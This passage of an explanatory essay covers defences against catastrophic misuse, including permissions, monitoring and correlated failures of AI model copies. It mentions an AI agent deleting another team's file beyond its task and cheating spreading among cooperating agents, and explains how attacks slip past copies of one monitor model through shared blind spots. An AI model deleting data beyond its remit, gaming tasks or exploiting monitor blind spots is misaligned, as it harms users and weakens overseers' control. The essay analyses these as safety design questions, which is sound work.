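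Waiting until the danger is obvious might avoid unnecessary surveillance, but Bostrom doubts that governments would then act quickly enough. The superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

### Limiting the damage

Vaccines, backups and spare hospital beds reduce the damage from an attack without requiring anyone to identify the attacker. They also help with accidents and natural disasters, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes on DNA screening, calls screening only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness for pandemics of any origin.

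Such preparations can have a disproportionate effect when damage spreads. If every infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If precautions cut the number each person infects by 40%, to 1.2, the tenth round has about six.

Resilience can also stop a single success from destroying a civilisation. In the example with ten expected successes, a civilisation that one success would destroy is almost certain to fall. If it could survive 19 successes, and they occurred independently, the risk would drop to about 0.3%, even with the same number of extreme actors and the same chances of success.

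Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience is the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and must become central. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, as only one of many defences. One reason they give is that highly capable models will remain widely available, so society can't rely on every model being well behaved or on keeping models away from dangerous users. The essay, which announces a new research organisation, doesn't estimate how much harm resilience could prevent.

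Society can also become less resilient as it adopts new technology. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn that AI is becoming essential to American critical infrastructure faster than the country is learning to guard against the risks. If a power company and a hospital both depend on the same AI system, one successful attack could disable both.

Nielsen points out that the danger of any technology depends on what surrounds it. Fire is easier to control in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and a pathogen is less dangerous to people who are already immune. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective inventions, such as better ways to detect outbreaks, and slowing down dangerous ones. But he thinks some weapons, possibly including nuclear bombs, may never have an adequate defence.

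### Protection that does not rely on a model's values

A developer can't reliably measure a language model's rarest behaviour, so it is safer to assume that some harmful runs will occur. The developer can then limit what the model is able to do, watch how it behaves in use, and correct faults quickly.

Permissions work best when ordinary software enforces them. An AI agent that organises a company's files may need to read and move them, but a separate program can require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. That rule would have protected the other team's file in the storage task Faisal described, whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. But an agent with few permissions is less useful, and people who have to approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them.

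Monitoring can catch misuse that permissions don't block. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It describes its combination of classifiers, training and later analysis as "defense in depth", in which no single layer has to be perfect.

Suppose a model performs a billion runs a day and one in 10 million is harmful, or 100 a day. If permissions block nine-tenths of these and monitoring stops nine-tenths of the rest, one a day gets through. Retraining the model until only one run in a billion was harmful would achieve the same result, but would be much harder for the developer to verify. The calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. Monitoring may also become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

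Fixing a fault quickly limits how many times it causes harm. A fault that causes 100 harmful runs a day will cause 3,000 if the developer takes 30 days to fix it, but 200 if the fix takes two days. A quick fix helps little when the first harmful run does irreversible damage.

### Why copies fail together and can be repaired together

A trick that fools one bank clerk may not fool the next, because people have different knowledge and habits. But copies of a language model share the same weights, so they all have the same weaknesses.

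Adding more copies of the same model is a poor way to make a monitoring system safer. If five reviewers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in 100,000 gets past all five. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same 10%, the extra four catch nothing more. If 1% of attacks fall into a shared blind spot, at least 1% will get through however many copies are added. A developer can use a different model as the monitor, but models trained on similar text may share some blind spots.

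Correlation between failures can raise or lower the risk of a disaster, depending on how many failures the disaster requires. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, at least one failure is almost certain, but 300 are practically impossible. If they instead fail only through a shared flaw, which has a 1% chance of appearing, either all 1,000 fail or none do. The risk of a disaster that requires one failure then falls from nearly 100% to 1%, while the risk of one that requires 300 rises from almost zero to 1%.

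A developer can also correct every copy of a model it runs at the same time, whereas even a perfect course against extremism would have to reach each extremist separately. After learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July with this protection for every user.

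A shared repair also spreads its mistakes to users everywhere. The new classifier, for example, flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. A developer can't repair copies it doesn't control, so anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can keep using the old version.

### How average values still matter

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, but his estimate excludes indirect effects. He accepts that changing preferences could be "a useful adjunct" to other defences. A shift in average values could strengthen those defences even if it had no effect on the extreme actors.

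A shift in average values could deprive the remaining extreme actors of money and shelter, as in Krueger and Malečková's second diagram, and of recruits. This would lower the chance of getting a weapon and using it successfully, but only for attackers who need other people's help.

More people might also report warnings. Suppose three acquaintances know about a plot and each has a 30% chance of telling someone who can stop it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret 34% of the time. If a campaign raises each person's chance to 50%, the plot stays secret 12.5% of the time, a drop of almost two-thirds without any change in the plotters. The real effect would probably be smaller, since a plotter's friends may be less responsive to a campaign than the average person, and some plotters tell nobody.

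Support for safeguards depends on people near the middle of the distribution, where a shift in the average changes the most minds. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of half a standard deviation can raise support for a law from 45% to 65%, which could decide whether a legislature requires screening of every buyer's DNA order. Frightened voters might also go too far and approve the mass imprisonment that Bostrom describes.

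The values of a typical language model matter in similar ways. A person who wants help with an attack is less likely to get it if most available models refuse. Typical behaviour also affects how far a rare failure spreads among AI agents that work together, as cheating spread in Vaid's experiments. If most agents refused to copy the cheating and alerted a person, one bad run would be less likely to lead to hundreds more.
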